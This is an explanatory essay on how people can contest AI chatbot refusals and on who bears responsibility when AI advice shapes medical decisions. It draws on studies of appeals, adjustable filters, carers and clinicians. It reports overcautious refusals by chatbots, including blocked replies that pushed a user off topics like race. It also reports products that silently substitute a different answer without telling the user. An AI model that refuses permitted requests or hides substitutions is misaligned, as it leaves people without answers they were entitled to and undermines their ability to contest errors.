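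| Account appeal | The company | A block, warning or suspension | It may take too long to be useful |
| Vetted access | The company, after checking who the user is | Future answers to that user | It excludes people without the right credentials |
| Filter settings | The user, within the company's limits | Future answers to that user | They can't correct a rule outside those limits |

The quickest way to contest a refusal is to explain the request. Daniel can do this by adding true information, such as who prescribed the medicines and what he is afraid of. If the chatbot then answers, the added information may have changed the response, or the response may have varied by chance. For about one Wikipedia page in 18, GPT-4.1 sometimes repeated the page and sometimes refused. An assessor should therefore send both the original question and the fuller one several times. If people succeed only by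 disguising what they want, users can't contest refusals by explaining, because the chatbot never evaluated whether an honest objection was sound.

Feedback buttons and appeals let users take a complaint to the company, but many users may not know how to use them. Few of the 14 tools in the University of Chicago review had policies that explained how to report a problem or appeal. The researchers also read more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in such tools. Users generally thought the tools were good at blocking obviously malicious material, but they complained of generic explanations, identical requests that produced different results, and appeals that could be extremely slow. One user was so afraid of setting off arbitrary warnings that they stopped using the tool.

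People who post on Reddit about moderation are more likely than others to have had trouble with it, so their posts are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Slowness would be a serious fault in Daniel's case, because his father needs his medicine tonight and an appeal that succeeded three weeks later would be useless to him.

Vetted access suits professionals who often need answers that would be risky to give to everyone. A pharmacist could prove her registration and then get detailed replies about overdoses. Daniel couldn't, although he has a good reason for asking. Vetted access therefore works best alongside a way to refer people like him to someone who has it.

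### A small trial of adjustable filters

Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024), in *Recourse for Reclamation*, tested filter settings with 30 volunteers from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and analysed the answers of 27. Each volunteer had two conversations of up to ten minutes about identity with Chinchilla, an early language model. A filter estimated the likelihood, from 0 to 1, that each of the model's replies was offensive.

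In one conversation, the filter blocked every reply that scored above a fixed limit. In the other, the volunteer had some control over replies that scored between 0.35 and 0.7. For each one, the system named the phrases it had flagged, asked whether the volunteer wanted to see the reply, and afterwards asked whether to filter similar replies in future. The filter still blocked anything above 0.7.

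The volunteers chose to see the reply every time, and 68.3 percent of the time they also allowed similar replies in future. The filter intervened 2.4 times per conversation, compared with 4.8. The average usability score rose from 58.9 to 66.8 out of 100.

But the volunteers were less likely to agree that they could modify the chatbot's replies when they had the settings than when they didn't. Chien and colleagues suggest that the settings may have raised expectations that the chatbot then didn't meet. Volunteers could decide whether to see a reply but couldn't get the chatbot to write a better one. This is a good reason not to treat a settings page as proof that users can contest refusals.

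When the system blocked a reply, it showed a note that it had triggered a safe response, followed by "I don't know". Several volunteers found this frustrating. One got so many of these replies to questions about race and LGBT rights that the conversation ended up being mostly about class. If users adapt to refusals by changing the subject instead of complaining, a company might wrongly conclude that nobody minded the refusals.

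The trial was tiny, all the volunteers worked for the company that ran it, and the model is now very old. The method also suits some refusals much better than others. An adult who chooses to read offensive language is mostly risking harm to herself, so there is little reason to stop her. But it would make no sense to let Daniel set his own limit for information that could kill someone else.

### How many mistakes get corrected?

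A company may report that half of all appeals against its refusals succeed even though it corrects few of its mistakes. Suppose it makes 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are mistaken. Users appeal against only 10 refusals, all of them mistaken, and the company reverses five. Half of the appeals succeeded, but the company corrected only 5 percent of its mistakes.

The share of mistakes that a company corrects is the share that users appeal against multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeed. Here that is 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.05. A company with a lower success rate can do much better if more people appeal:

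| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken refusals | 100 | 100 |
| Mistakes that users appealed against | 10 | 60 |
| Mistakes reversed | 5 | 24 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 50% | 40% |
| Mistakes corrected | 5% | 24% |

The success rate also depends on how many people appeal correct refusals. If 40 of the first company's users did this and all lost, its success rate would fall from 50 to 10 percent, although it would still correct the same five mistakes.

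Silent refusals reduce the share of mistakes that a company corrects. Suppose the first company also gave substitute answers to another 200 requests without telling the users, and 50 of those requests should have had a proper answer. Nobody appeals against a refusal they haven't noticed, so the company would correct five of 150 mistakes, or about 3 percent. Its appeal statistics would not change.

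The assessor needs a random sample of all the conversations in which the product withheld something, not only those in which the user appealed. If reviewers judge 40 of 400 sampled refusals to be mistaken, he can estimate that 10 percent of all refusals are mistaken, give or take about 3 percentage points. The reviewers shouldn't know which refusals users appealed. They should also read some apparently ordinary answers, to find cases where the product substituted a different answer without telling the user.

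He should then ask what happened to the people who didn't appeal. Some will have found the answer elsewhere within a minute and won't care about the refusal. Others will have thought the refusal was fair, not noticed it, or not known they could appeal. Some, like Daniel, will have closed the window and guessed the answer.

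## When the decision has no single maker

All the tests so far assume that one identifiable person receives the information, makes the decision and answers for the result. So does medical consent, in which a surgeon explains an operation, the patient says yes or no, and everyone knows whose decision it was. Marta roughly fits this description when she halves her tablet alone at home, but many people who use AI don't.

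A company may settle much of a decision before the user types anything. In an interview for *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a man with mild cognitive impairment described trying to change the time of a reminder. The designers had required a relative to confirm the change by face recognition, so he couldn't make it alone.

The user and the AI may also reason together. Another man in the study had mislaid his medicine, and an AI system helped him remember where it was by asking whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before. It matters little which of them deserves the credit for that, but it would matter more if a similar exchange had led him to stop taking the medicine, because he might be unable to say which reasons were his own.

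People other than the user may interpret an AI system's answer or carry it out. One man got advice from a system not to decide alone, so he handed his phone to his daughter, who read the advice and told him what to do.

Finally, the person affected may never use the AI. Daniel's father bears the risk of the guessed dose, but he took no part in the conversation. In some tuberculosis screening programmes, software classifies a patient's chest X-ray, and the patient may not know that the software exists.

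In all these situations, a good test result can mislead. Marta could carefully weigh every option a chatbot gives her and never consider the one its operator left out. A carer could understand an answer perfectly while the person taking the tablet knows nothing about it. Even if Daniel passed every test, an assessor would not know whether his father had agreed to anything.

### When a carer passes on the answer

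Meng and colleagues studied 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment (22 mild, 12 moderate and 11 severe). They interviewed 31 of them directly. For the other 14, including everyone with severe impairment, they interviewed a carer, either a doctor or a relative. The AI systems included medical question-answering assistants, health apps, memory training tools and companion chatbots.

When users had greater impairment, carers handled more of the steps between the AI's answer and the user's action, and the answer often reached the user as an instruction. One relative said, "We basically click for him, and he just follows." A doctor said that carers choose for a patient who doesn't understand the options and then tell him what to do next.

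In one case, a doctor checked the AI's suggestions before telling the patient whether to act on them. Such a check could prevent people from automatically following bad advice, but it also moves authority from the patient to the doctor, who now decides which suggestions the patient hears about.

The evidence that carers protect users is weak. Meng and colleagues relied on carers' recollections and didn't count how often users followed bad advice with and without a carer's help, so they say only that carers' checks could reduce the problem. A man who "just follows" may also be complying as automatically as before, but with a different adviser. The researchers also didn't test whether the carers weighed the AI's advice themselves. In the experiments on weighing advice, people often followed wrong answers, so a tired relative might well pass one on.

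Users with mild impairment often resented these safeguards. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," said one man whose system kept telling him to consult his family. A woman complained that features meant to help her forced her to involve other people in tasks she could have done alone.

The accounts of people with severe impairment contained almost no complaints, but Meng and colleagues warn that a company shouldn't conclude from this that the safeguards suit them. Such users may be less able to notice or express a problem, may use AI less often, or may have got used to the restrictions. A carer's remark that one woman "just does whatever she's told" fits any of these explanations. A lack of complaints doesn't prove that something is wrong either. A man with moderate impairment said that he would once have been angry to get such limited information, but that it now suited him.

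Suppose Walter, who has moderate dementia, has felt drowsy since he started taking a new pill. His daughter Ruth asks a health app about the drowsiness.

| Stage | What it contains |
|---|---|
| The app's answer | The tablet may be causing the drowsiness. He could take it at bedtime, ask the pharmacist about a lower dose, or wait a week to see if it passes. |
| What Ruth tells Walter | "Take it at bedtime from now on." |
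| What Walter says later | "Ruth moved my tablet." |

Ruth's instruction is much easier to follow than the app's answer, but it leaves out two of the options and the doubt about the cause. An assessor should compare all three versions, then offer Walter the missing options in simple words. If he can say which option he prefers and why, Ruth made a decision he could have made with her help.

### A clinic where both sides consult AI

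Marta finally sees her doctor on Thursday. She tells him she thinks her tablet is making her ankles swell, but she doesn't mention the chatbot or that she gets breathless on the stairs. The doctor enters her account into a decision-support tool built on a language model, and the tool suggests a different tablet. He prescribes it without mentioning the tool, and Marta agrees. They have made the decision together, each unaware that the other used an AI system.

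*The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on patients who consult chatbots alongside psychiatric care. It describes a shift from a two-way relationship between patient and clinician to a three-way one that includes the language model. The clinician usually knows about the chatbot only through what the patient brings to the appointment, and may not realise that the chatbot has already influenced how the patient describes her symptoms.

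Marta's silence is probably common, although the figures come from mental health care. The review cites a survey of 1,200 psychologists, 77 percent of whom had treated patients who used AI for mental health support. Another survey covered 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. About one in five had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3 percent of those had told nobody. The users were also more likely than other respondents to have discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months, so some of them probably had a chance to mention the chatbot and didn't. However, the survey had no specific question about telling a doctor, and adults with swollen ankles may be more open about using a chatbot than teenagers with depression.

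Marta's silence about the chatbot could make the doctor too confident. He hears her blame the tablet, and then the tool suggests the same thing. He seems to have two independent opinions, but hers came from a chatbot that worked from the same incomplete account as the tool. If two advisers are each wrong in 10 of 100 cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in about one. If they go wrong for the same reason, such as a missing symptom, both could be wrong in all 10.

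In this clinic, the doctor and Marta need to understand different things. The doctor needs to know what information the tool lacked, because he can examine Marta and ask about her breathing. Marta needs to understand the new tablet, its risks and the alternatives. She also needs to know about the tool if it largely determined the recommendation.

If the doctor examined Marta and would have chosen the new tablet anyway, the tool was little more than a reference book. If he simply passed on its suggestion, Marta believes she is accepting a doctor's judgement when no doctor has made one. That false belief weakens her consent, even if the tablet is the right one. Only she can consent to taking it, however sure the doctor is that the tool is right.

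Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, consider what should happen if a patient asks the doctor not to use a language model. They think her refusal is meaningful only if she knows that a model is involved, understands what it contributes and can tell which uses the clinic could avoid. They compare the model to a trainee who takes part in an operation. Patients have an interest in knowing who is involved, even though the trainee isn't a treatment.

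Temsah and colleagues also distinguish two things Marta might be asking for. She might want the doctor to keep her details out of an outside company's tool, which is a strong claim because it only requires him to leave something out. Or she might want the clinic to provide a service without AI, which could take extra staff and time. They think a clinic has no general duty to run two systems in parallel.

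The clinic may be able to stop using a tool that suggests treatments but unable to remove the AI built into its record-keeping. Temsah and colleagues want the doctor to explain which uses he can avoid, describe any drawbacks, such as a slower review, and record what he and the patient agree. They add that refusing can be rational, for example when nobody has shown that the model works well for people like the patient. Their paper is an ethical argument, and they note that researchers still need to find out how many patients would refuse and whether refusing affects their health.

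The doctor has no similar power over Marta's chatbot, but he can ask her about it. Kahlon and colleagues describe a proposal for clinicians to treat AI use as normal, ask what the patient found helpful before raising concerns, and invite the patient to bring the conversation to the appointment. They note that there is no evidence yet that asking about chatbots improves psychiatric outcomes. Asking Marta would take a minute and might bring up the breathlessness.

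### Drawing a decision map

An assessor can map these cases by asking who set the options, who advised, who could stop the decision, who is affected and who answers for it:

| | Marta at home | Walter's bedtime tablet | Marta at the clinic | Tuberculosis screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the options? | The chatbot's developer and operator | The app's operator, then Ruth | The tool's supplier and the doctor | The software company and the screening programme |
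| Who advised? | The chatbot | The app and Ruth | Both AI systems and the doctor | The software |
| Who could stop it? | Marta | Ruth, and Walter if he knew the alternatives | Marta and the doctor | Possibly nobody |
| Who is affected? | Marta | Walter | Marta | The patient and anyone the patient infects |
| Who answers? | Marta for her choice, the operator for the advice | Ruth and the operator | The doctor, the clinic and the supplier | Unclear |

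It is best to start with the person affected and work backwards, because the user is the easiest to see but may not be the most important. A program can appear in the map as an adviser, but the last row must be a person or an organisation. Someone should count as able to stop a decision only if they knew about it, had time to think and could say no without anyone else's permission. A doctor who gets ten seconds to approve each result doesn't meet this standard, even if the clinic officially calls it a review.

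The last column comes from *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026), which examines diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa. Trained readers of chest X-rays are scarce in Tanzania, so screening programmes there have used software to read them. In an early study, the software had an accuracy score of 0.84, meaning that given X-rays from one person with tuberculosis and one without, it rated the first as the more likely case 84 percent of the time. Someone it wrongly clears may go home untreated and infect others.

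According to Brown and Yamoah, programmes don't tell these patients that software has analysed their X-rays or give them a formal way to ask for a human check. They argue that accountability normally rests with whoever makes the decision, so it becomes unclear who is accountable when no clinician reviews the result. They relied on published research and guidance, not interviews with patients, so some clinics may explain more than the documents suggest. Withdrawing the software wouldn't obviously help, because a clinic without a radiologist might then have nobody to read the X-rays.

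### Supported, shared and substitute decisions

Lawyers and doctors have long dealt with decisions that involve several people, and they use three main models. In supported decision-making, a person gets help but makes the decision. In shared decision-making, two people, usually a patient and a clinician, decide together. In substitute decision-making, someone else decides for the person.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people the same legal capacity as everyone else and obliges states to provide the support people need to use it. In *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, interprets this to mean that support must respect the person's will and preferences and never turn into substitute decision-making. If serious efforts fail to establish what someone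 wants, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on what they think is good for her.

The Committee wants states to abolish substitute decision-making completely. It repeated this in its 2025 recommendations to North Korea, which the International Disability Alliance (2025) reproduces.

The Committee also objects to tests of whether someone can understand and weigh information, which much of the assessment of AI advice relies on. It says that authorities apply these tests in a discriminatory way and wrongly presume that they can see into a person's mind. This is a strong objection to taking Walter's decision away because he gave poor answers, but a much weaker one to using his answers only to find out what help he needs.

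The Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales still allows others to decide in the best interests of a person who lacks capacity. In *Support for decision-making guidance in England*, Craigie, Alley and colleagues (2025) trace the disagreement between the Act and the convention to different ideas of what makes someone an agent. Certain mental abilities are essential under the Act, whereas on the view behind the convention, will and preferences are enough and other people can supply the missing skills.

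Craigie and colleagues also describe a middle position from Australia, which treats support and substitution as a spectrum. On this view, Ruth could choose for Walter on a bad day and still be supporting him, as long as she based the choice mainly on what he wants. If he can't compare three options but clearly hates feeling groggy at breakfast, she can choose with that in mind. The choice is harder if he also hates any change to his routine. A Scottish review of mental health law found no agreed method for assessing will and preferences or resolving conflicts between them.

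Ireland has turned these ideas into formal arrangements. The Law Reform Commission's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* (2015) is the current text of the law, which came into operation on 26 April 2023, according to *Decision Support Service* (Flynn, 2024). McCaffery and Walsh (2026), in *A guide to the Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015*, explain five arrangements to doctors. Two of them, enduring powers of attorney and advance healthcare directives, let people plan for a time when they can no longer decide. The other three cover decisions in the present:

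| Arrangement | Who decides | How it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making assistance agreement | The person, with an assistant's help | The person appoints the assistant |
| Co-decision-making agreement | The person and the co-decision-maker, jointly | The person appoints the co-decision-maker |
| Decision-making representation order | The representative, within the limits of the order | A court appoints the representative because the person can't decide even with support |

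An assistant explains relevant information to the person, finds out what she wants, and helps her make, express and carry out the decision. Under section 14, in the Law Reform Commission's text, the assistant may not decide for her, and the resulting decision is legally hers "for all purposes". Medical Independent (2023), an Irish newspaper for doctors, compares the role to that of an adult child who comes to an elderly parent's appointment to listen and ask questions the parent forgot.

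If Ruth were Walter's assistant, she would have to explain all three options and find out which he preferred. Telling him "Take it at bedtime from now on" would overstep her role. If she were his co-decision-maker, they would have to agree on the bedtime dose.

The Irish Act requires an assistant to be an adult, so an app can't be one. An app could do some of an assistant's work, such as explaining the options in simple words, but it can't take on an assistant's legal duties.

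Some of the Act's safeguards would still be useful for AI products. The official form can require a statement that the person has understood what the appointment means, or that someone other than the proposed assistant has explained it. An app designed for Walter to rely on should not be his only source of information about what relying on it means. Walter could also end an assistance agreement at any time, which the man with the locked reminder was not free to do with his. Meng and colleagues suggest letting users say how much they want carers involved and mark some decisions as their own.

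### Can an AI become a substitute decision-maker?

In *AIs as Substitute Decision-Makers* (2019), Kerr and Gruben noticed that patients seemed to be gaining more control through supported decision-making, while doctors were starting to hand decisions over to diagnostic software.

To explain how this might happen, Kerr and Gruben borrow the idea of an "agentic shift" from the psychologist Stanley Milgram's work on obedience, in which people who carry out someone else's decision stop feeling responsible for it. They compare this to drivers who follow a navigation system even though they suspect it is taking them the wrong way, an example they support with personal experience. They expect doctors to treat diagnostic AI the same way, but this is a hypothesis.

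They also argue that doctors who make this shift give up moral responsibility and, in some cases, legal liability. But feeling less responsible doesn't reduce a person's responsibility. Marta's doctor may feel that the tool chose her new tablet, but he still signed the prescription and could have examined her first.

The comparison with human substitutes is more useful for showing what an AI lacks. As Kerr and Gruben explain, a human substitute must try to decide as the patient would have, based on her earlier wishes, values and beliefs. The substitute may turn to her best interests only if these are unknown. Someone has to appoint a human substitute, or the law has to identify one, so there is a person whose choices others can question. If Ruth stopped reading the app's answers and gave Walter whatever it suggested, the app would have a substitute's power without any of these duties. Ruth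 would still have these duties morally but would be failing to carry them out.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar division of labour in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about the data behind the score. SCHUFA provided the score and a general description of its method, but kept the details and their weighting secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

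The Court disagreed and held that Article 22 of the GDPR covers the score itself if the lender draws strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was low.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score. The applicant would have a right to an explanation from the lender, but the lender usually couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

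This makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules on automated decisions by letting another company send the refusal. But the Court didn't say exactly how much reliance counts as drawing strongly on a score, and a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions isn't enough to show it. If a lender refuses 196 of 200 applicants with low scores, its staff may never look beyond the score, or most of those applicants may have had other problems.

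The most informative cases are applicants with low scores but strong evidence in their favour, such as a secure job and savings. If the lender refuses 38 of 40 such people but accepts nearly everyone with similar evidence and a high score, the score effectively determines the decision. The same method would work at Marta's clinic, where an assessor could look for patients whose examination gave evidence against the tool's suggestion and count how often the doctor followed the tool anyway. Article 22 is less certain to apply to such a tool, since that would depend on how it affects patients and how heavily doctors rely on it.

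### If many people decided, does anyone answer?

One objection to considering so many contributors is that every decision has countless influences. Marta's mother may have taught her not to bother doctors, and the person who wrote the medicine leaflet chose which side effects to list first. If they all helped make the decision, the term "decision-maker" loses its meaning. It may also become impossible to hold anyone responsible, which political theorists call the problem of many hands.

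Suppose Walter takes his tablet at bedtime, gets up drowsy in the night, falls and breaks his wrist. The developer says it only supplied the model. The operator says its terms tell users to consult a professional. The hospital that recommended the app says it never told anyone to change the timing, and Ruth says she did what the app suggested. All of these statements are true, but none of them gives Walter an explanation or a remedy.

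The best reply is to separate three things that usually go together when one person decides. Influence is how much someone's contribution changed the outcome. Authority is the right to make or stop the decision. Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and put right one's own part in it. Walter's case then looks like this:

| | Influence on the bedtime dose | Authority | Accountable for |
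|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Some, through the model | Over the model | Faults it knew about or should have found |
| Operator | A lot, because the app suggested bedtime without asking about falls | Over the app | The missing question |
| Hospital | Some, because it recommended the app | Over which apps it recommends | Any failure to check the app first |
| Ruth | A lot, because she picked the option | None unless Walter or a court gave it to her | Not telling Walter about the other options |
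| Walter | Very little | Over his own treatment, with support | Very little, because nobody offered him a choice |

When several people contribute to a harm, each is fully accountable for their own mistake. If a surgeon leaves a swab inside a patient and a nurse miscounts the swabs, neither mistake makes the other person less responsible. Likewise, the operator's failure to ask about falls doesn't excuse the hospital for recommending an app it hadn't checked.

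The table also addresses the complaint about countless influences, because it limits the map to people who had authority over some part of the decision, bear its effects, or could reasonably have foreseen the harm and done something about it. Marta's mother may have influenced her more than any company did, but she had no authority over the tablet and couldn't have foreseen the chatbot's advice, so she can be left off the map.

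Walter's case has two mismatches that need different remedies. He had authority but almost no influence, so Ruth should start offering him the options. The operator had a lot of influence but may never hear about the fall, so it needs a way to receive such reports and a duty to act on them. Ruth should also be held much less accountable than the operator. She was tired, meant well and was looking after only her father, while the operator had time to test its advice and may be giving it to thousands of people. It may be enough for her to explain what she did and do it differently next time.

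Estimating influence is the weakest part of this method. Ruth might have thought of bedtime without the app, and after the accident she has a reason to say she wouldn't have. The assessor can check what the app suggested but can only guess what she would have done without it. So accountability shouldn't depend on exact shares of influence. The operator should have asked about falls whether or not its answer changed Ruth's mind.

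The reply works less well for tuberculosis screening. Separating influence, authority and accountability shows that nobody clearly answers for a missed case, but it doesn't make anyone accountable. Brown and Yamoah propose that such systems should always let a human override the result, and that patients should learn about the AI in terms they can understand. A clinic could then name the nurse on duty to override the software when needed. But if she has never learned to read a chest X-ray, she would take the blame for mistakes she couldn't have caught. The organisation that chose to run the software without a trained reader should answer for the cases the software misses.

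## Setting the standard and running a full assessment

Suppose Marta catches six of ten errors planted in a chatbot's advice. An assessor who knows this, and knows who is responsible for the advice, still has to decide whether six is enough.

### Should the standard rise with the stakes?

Many writers on medical capacity would say that the standard depends on what could go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses a safe treatment that she will die without. A mistaken refusal would kill her, while a mistaken acceptance would do little harm. On this view, doctors may require better understanding and reasoning from her to honour a refusal than to honour consent. She could therefore be competent to accept the treatment but not to refuse it.

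Critics object that a person's abilities don't change with the risk. The encyclopedia compares such a person to a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her chance of failing is one in ten whether she is making breakfast or trying to get into chef school. Culver and Gert add that doctors assess competence partly so that a competent patient can choose either option.

Defenders of the higher standard reply that society assesses capacity in order to balance a patient's freedom against her welfare. If only freedom mattered, doctors would honour any choice she managed to express. When one option puts her welfare at much greater risk, it seems fair to hold her to a higher standard before she takes it.

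Both sides have a point, because measuring an ability is separate from deciding how much of it to require. A 90 percent success rate is fine for making omelettes but terrible for landing aeroplanes. The objection implies that the assessor should record Marta's six out of ten whatever the AI's advice is about, and the proposal implies that six may be enough for advice about films but too few for heart medicines.

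To fit AI advice, the proposal needs to apply the higher standard to the riskier action, whether or not the AI recommended it. In the medical example, the doctor's recommendation is good, so refusing it is the riskier choice, but nobody can assume that a chatbot's advice is good. If it suggests halving a tablet, following the advice may be riskier than ignoring it, but if it suggests calling an ambulance, ignoring it is usually riskier. An assessor who demanded better reasons only from people who disagreed with the AI would repeat the old mistake of treating disagreement with a doctor as incapacity.

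### A verdict on a person or on a product

The standard for a person also has an upper limit. According to the encyclopedia, any acceptable account of capacity must count most ordinary adults as capable most of the time. If most people fail a test, the result may still reveal something important, but probably about the advice or how the product presents it.

Even experts can do badly when advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists,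 the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. The product was simulated and its errors were frequent, so these figures don't show how often radiologists go wrong at work. But following bad advice shouldn't count as proof that a person can't decide for herself, because many expert radiologists would fail that test too.

A verdict on a person's capacity has to be yes or no, although the underlying abilities come in degrees, because somebody must make the final decision about her treatment. A mistaken "no" takes away an important right. A product has no such right, so an assessor can approve it for some questions and not others, or send it back for changes, without anybody losing control over their own life. The law presumes that an adult has capacity, but it would be sensible to make a company show that its health tool is fit to use.

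*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* presents a test that scores how well individuals handle AI advice in organisational decisions. A low score might justify offering training to an employee, but it would not justify stopping her from using a health app at home, where she is entitled to take advice from anyone she likes.

### An invented assessment of a health-advice tool

Suppose a company has built an app that answers questions about everyday medicines. An assessor recruits 200 adults who resemble its likely users and gives each one a written case. The app gives correct advice to 100 of them, chosen at random, and wrong advice to the other 100. Each participant then decides what the person in the case should do.

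| | Followed the advice | Didn't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 85 | 15 |
| Wrong advice | 40 | 60 |

The testers followed right advice 45 percentage points more often than wrong advice. With samples of this size, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.12

so the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 33 to 57 points. The testers were clearly responding to the quality of the advice. (Some would have reached the same decision alone, so a third group without the app would show how much the advice itself contributed.)

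The assessor still can't tell from this whether the app is good enough. Suppose 10,000 people each ask it one question and it gives wrong advice 5 percent of the time. If they behave like the testers, 200 of the 500 people who get wrong advice will follow it. Of the 9,500 who get correct advice, 1,425 will reject it.

For each of the 200 people who followed the app's harmful advice, about seven rejected good advice. Following wrong advice therefore does more total harm only if each case is more than about seven times as harmful as a case of rejecting right advice.

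It may well do that much harm for some questions. If Marta wrongly halves her tablet and delays treatment for heart trouble, she could end up in hospital, whereas rejecting sound advice to halve it might mean a few more days of swollen ankles. When the advice is to go to an emergency department, wrongly rejecting it is the worse mistake, because the person may die, while following it needlessly wastes an evening. The assessor should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of advice the app gives.

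The result also depends heavily on how often the app is wrong:

| App's error rate | Users who follow wrong advice | Users who reject right advice | Cost ratio at which the harms are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 1,485 | 37 |
| 5% | 200 | 1,425 | 7 |
| 20% | 800 | 1,200 | 1.5 |

As the app gets more accurate, needless distrust becomes a larger share of the remaining problem. The ratios are also uncertain because each group has only 100 testers. The true ratio in the middle row could easily be from about 4 to 12.

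Setting a pass mark on the difference, such as 45 points, involves a judgement about how harmful each kind of mistake is. One percentage point is five people among the 500 who get wrong advice and 95 people among the 9,500 who get right advice, so weighting the two points equally means treating following wrong advice as 19 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. Counting the total number of mistakes means treating the two as equally harmful. Any other pass mark also involves a judgement about harm, so the assessor should state that judgement openly and settle it before seeing the results. The company shouldn't settle it alone, because it may gain from users trusting the app.

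### The other checks

The experiment covers only how testers weigh advice. A few short checks can complete the assessment. The assessor should question testers only after they have made their decisions, because a question about the app's limits might make them more careful.

| Check | What the assessor does | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Asks all 200 testers what information the app had | 100 thought it had seen the patient's medical records |
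| Authorisation | Asks the 125 testers who followed the advice for a reason of their own, without the app in front of them | 90 gave one |
| Contesting advice | Sends the app 50 sound and 50 unsound objections | It changed its advice after 30 sound and 10 unsound ones |
| Contesting refusals | Appeals against 20 refusals that reviewers consider mistaken | The company reversed two |
| Lasting correction | Reports five clear mistakes and asks the same questions a month later | All five mistakes were still there |

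If the app can also book appointments or order medicines, the assessor should add some planted requests that go beyond what the tester allowed.

As with Marta's question sheet, a single total would hide serious problems, such as the five mistakes that the company never corrected.

The assessor can learn more by comparing the checks with each other. Suppose that, of the 100 testers who got wrong advice, 50 thought the app had seen the records, and 30 of them followed the advice, compared with 10 of the other 50. The false belief may be causing much of the problem, but people who hold it may also be more trusting in general. To find out, the assessor can have the app tell a random half of a new group, "I haven't seen any medical records." If those testers follow less of the wrong advice than the other half and just as much of the right advice, the company can improve the app at little cost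 by adding that sentence.

### Support before exclusion

An assessor should respond to a poor result by helping the person before considering whether to remove their access. According to the encyclopedia's discussion of capacity, someone with moderate dementia may be more confused in an unfamiliar place or with a stranger. The assessor should therefore test Walter, the drowsy man with dementia, at home, with Ruth or someone else he knows, and at the time of day when he is most alert. If he still gets the options wrong, the assessor can use teach-back.

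If Walter can't compare the options even with all this help, his wishes still matter. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many patients with mid-stage Alzheimer's disease can still value things, although they can no longer work out how to get them. Others should then help them pursue what they value, within reason.

The company can support users by changing the app. It can correct false beliefs, make the app ask about missing symptoms, or have it refer users to a pharmacist before they change a dose. If users still follow dangerous advice about heart medicines, the company can remove that advice for everyone and leave the rest of the app unchanged. This is usually fairer than screening out users who seem vulnerable, because they may have the fewest other people to ask.

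### Designs that make people stop and think

Researchers have tried to build support into products with cognitive forcing functions, steps that make people think before going on. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested two of these in an experiment published in January 2026. The 214 participants each reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, the AI showed a plan followed by a draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

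The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group had to pick at least one step in the plan and identify what the AI must have assumed. Another chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and the fourth just clicked "Proceed".

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively without increasing mental effort. The people who answered it accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was statistically significant only when compared with the "what if" group, which accepted the most. The improvement over having no exercise could have been due to chance.

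Another of their analyses, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, gave the opposite result. The assumptions group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group with no exercise. This analysis also reverses the simpler finding that people did worse on the tasks with errors, so they may have coded right and wrong answers the wrong way round, but that is only a guess. Until someone resolves the conflict, the experiment is weak evidence that the question helps.

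Overall mental load didn't differ significantly between the four groups, but people found the assumptions question less demanding than the two exercises together. They rated the combination as more helpful than either exercise alone, although it didn't significantly improve their accuracy. A company that chose a design by asking users what helped could therefore choose one that doesn't improve their accuracy.

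In separate interviews with 12 people, the exercises prompted some participants to examine steps they had skipped. One had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it, then noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information nobody had given it. Marta could ask whether her own chatbot does the same.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a trial that gives stronger evidence for a simpler method. In a university data science course, 129 students each wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it, four sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. All the students had to accept or reject each suggestion, and a random half also had to write a brief reason each time.

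| | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reason required | 81% | 65% |
| Reason required | 86% | 41% |

The gap between sound and flawed suggestions grew from 16 to 45 points. Writing reasons took time, and among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the typical time spent deciding rose from about two minutes to five.

The reasons students gave were often thin. Students accepted flawed suggestions with remarks such as "extra evidence always nice", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary". Requiring reasons may have worked partly by making people slow down.

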